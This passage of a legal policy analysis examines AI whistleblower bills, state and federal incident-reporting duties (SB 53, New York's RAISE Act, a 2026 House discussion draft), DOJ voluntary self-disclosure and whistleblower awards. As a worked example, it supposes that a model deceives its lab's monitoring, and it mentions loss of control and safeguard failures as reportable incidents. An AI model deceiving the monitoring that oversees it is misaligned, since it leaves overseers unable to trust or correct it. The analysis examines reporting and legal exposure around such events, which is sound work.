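Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but object to its wording about a company's failure to respond appropriately to a danger. An employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company had handled it badly, and the company could cite almost any response in its defence. A lab that added a weak filter to the network-breaching model might argue that the researcher had lost protection. SB 53 has no such condition, so on this point it already protects a safety tester in California better than the federal bill would.

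They also want Congress to:

- protect people who report violations of state AI laws
- cover outside evaluators who test a lab's models but do not work for it
- presume that punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation, unless the company proves otherwise
- fine companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each act of retaliation
- make clear that compensation includes lost equity.

The second proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), is a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, dated 2 June 2026. It would require developers to report incidents to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation within 15 days. Any unauthorised access to a model's weights, any loss of control and any failure of a model's safeguards would count as an incident, even if it injured no one. A developer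 would therefore probably have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

The draft also comes closest to requiring reports of capabilities found in testing. Large developers would have to hire licensed independent auditors. If an auditor decided that a new capability had invalidated an earlier finding that the developer was adequately controlling its risks, the auditor would have seven days to tell the government. Developers could face penalties of up to $1 million for each day they broke the reporting rules.

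Section 113 offers employees and contractors much the same remedies as Grassley's bill. They would first complain to the Labor Department, and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. The section mainly protects reports of federal violations. It may also protect reports of danger, because it refers to the law that covers such reports by federal employees, but a court would have to decide how that law applies to a private company.

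Section 121 would stop states from enforcing any law that specifically regulates the development of AI models. That would probably override the parts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act that concern models still in development. States could still apply general laws, including ordinary whistleblower statutes, and regulate models after their release. The effect on SB 53's own whistleblower rules is less clear, because they govern employment but apply only to frontier developers. The override and the federal reporting duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, while Section 113 has no expiry date.

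Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026, and the June draft had no bill number. If this Congress doesn't pass them, supporters will have to start again in the next one, as with the chip-export bill.

### Whether a compulsory report can still be voluntary

A lab that must report misconduct to a state can usually still earn federal leniency by voluntarily reporting it to DOJ. Under the CEP, an existing duty to report misconduct rules out a declination only if the duty is to report to DOJ, and the state laws normally require reports to state offices.

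The two reports also tend to cover different facts. An incident report describes what a model did, while the federal crime is more likely to be something an executive said about it. If a model deceives a lab's monitoring, SB 53 may require the lab to report the deception, but it doesn't require the lab to report that a manager lied to the Defense Department about how well the monitoring worked. The lab can still voluntarily report the lie to DOJ.

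The 24-hour rule is riskier because a lab might satisfy it by calling the FBI, which is part of DOJ, and prosecutors could then argue that the report was not voluntary. In California, the lab could answer that it was free to choose another suitable authority. That answer would be weaker under the Great American AI Act, which would require a report to a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction over the incident. Even if prosecutors won the argument, the lab might still get near-miss treatment.

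A report to a state agency does not normally count as a report to DOJ, and a lab that files one may not realize that DOJ could learn of the incident from the state before the lab reports it to DOJ. California's Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports to the federal government, and New York's office may send them to other government bodies.

Suppose a lab learns on 1 March 2027 that a model has deceived its monitoring, and the lab's lawyers discover the manager's lie to the Defense Department the same day. If both state laws apply, the lab must report the deception to New York by 4 March and to California by 16 March. California forwards the report to DOJ on 20 March, and DOJ starts asking about the lab's contracts. If the lab reports the lie on 1 May, prosecutors could say an investigation was already imminent. The 120-day exception would help only if an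 employee had reported the lie both internally and to DOJ.

A cautious lab that finds a possible federal crime behind an incident should therefore contact DOJ the same day it files with the state. This gives the lab only days to decide whether to do so, although DOJ's promptness test often allows months.

### Whether a compulsory report can lead prosecutors to employees

California and New York ask for only the date of the event, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model in an incident report. Neither state asks who was responsible. Reports under the EU code contain more, including the chain of events and the root cause, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

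Even a short report can help an investigator by showing when the lab knew about a problem. New York's rule is especially useful for this because, to work out when the 72-hour reporting period began, a lab has to establish when it learned enough to suspect an incident. That usually means finding out who knew what. Prosecutors can subpoena the records of that inquiry and compare them with what executives were telling investors at the time.

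DOJ is more likely to learn individuals' names through employees' reports. If a safety tester tells California's Attorney General that a particular manager ignored a warning, the state may forward that report to the federal government too. Both states exempt incident reports from public records requests, and California also exempts employee reports, but a grand jury can still obtain them.

A company can't refuse to file by invoking the right against self-incrimination, which belongs only to individuals. Neither state law bars prosecutors from using the reports. Companies that sign the EU code recognise that reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", but the code doesn't bind American prosecutors.

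Managers who fear an investigation have a reason to keep incident reports vague. At present, a misleading report to a state exposes the lab mainly to a civil penalty. Under the Great American AI Act, the report would go to a federal agency, so a knowing lie in it could be a federal crime. The draft act also says that no government may use information shared with the Center "to regulate" the company's activities. Those words probably would not stop a prosecution, and they probably do not cover incident reports.

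### Arguments for and against paying AI whistleblowers

Arguments for whistleblower awards have mainly concerned particular crimes, such as chip smuggling. None of the amendments that Gitau and colleagues propose to Grassley's bill would add an award.

Some arguments for awards also apply to AI dangers. A researcher who speaks out may lose equity as well as a salary, as Kokotajlo risked doing at OpenAI. Gitau and colleagues point out that courts have not settled whether whistleblowers can recover equity they have not yet earned. An award could cover such losses even when a lawsuit would not.

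However, a share of the fine would often be too small to do this. If whistleblowers received 10% to 30% of the fine, as they do under the SEC's program, California's maximum penalty would yield an award of $100,000 to $300,000, and New York's would yield $300,000 to $900,000. European fines could support much larger awards. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, and a 10% award would be €60 million.

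A more basic problem arises when no one has broken a law, because there is no fine to share with the whistleblower. The government would have to pay from its own budget and decide how much each reported danger was worth. It might also pay safety testers for finding problems their employers already pay them to find.

Poor claims could be a bigger problem in a reward programme for AI whistleblowers than in the federal fraud programmes, because vague warnings about AI would be harder to sort than accusations of fraud. Another concern is that payment could displace other motives for reporting at AI labs, where several employees have spoken out with no prospect of payment.

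The Institute for Law & AI warns that overly broad whistleblower protection could let companies take rivals' secrets by hiring their staff, and could help hostile groups reproduce a dangerous capability. The Institute was discussing protection rather than payment, but the chance of a large award would give employees another reason to take sensitive files. A programme could reduce that risk by paying only for confidential reports to the government.

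The case for paying whistleblowers is much stronger when a lab has hidden something the law required it to report. The government then has a violation to prove and a fine to share, and it doesn't have to put a price on the danger itself. California could create such an award without changing what labs must disclose, but it would probably have to raise its $1 million penalty for the award to make up for a lost career.
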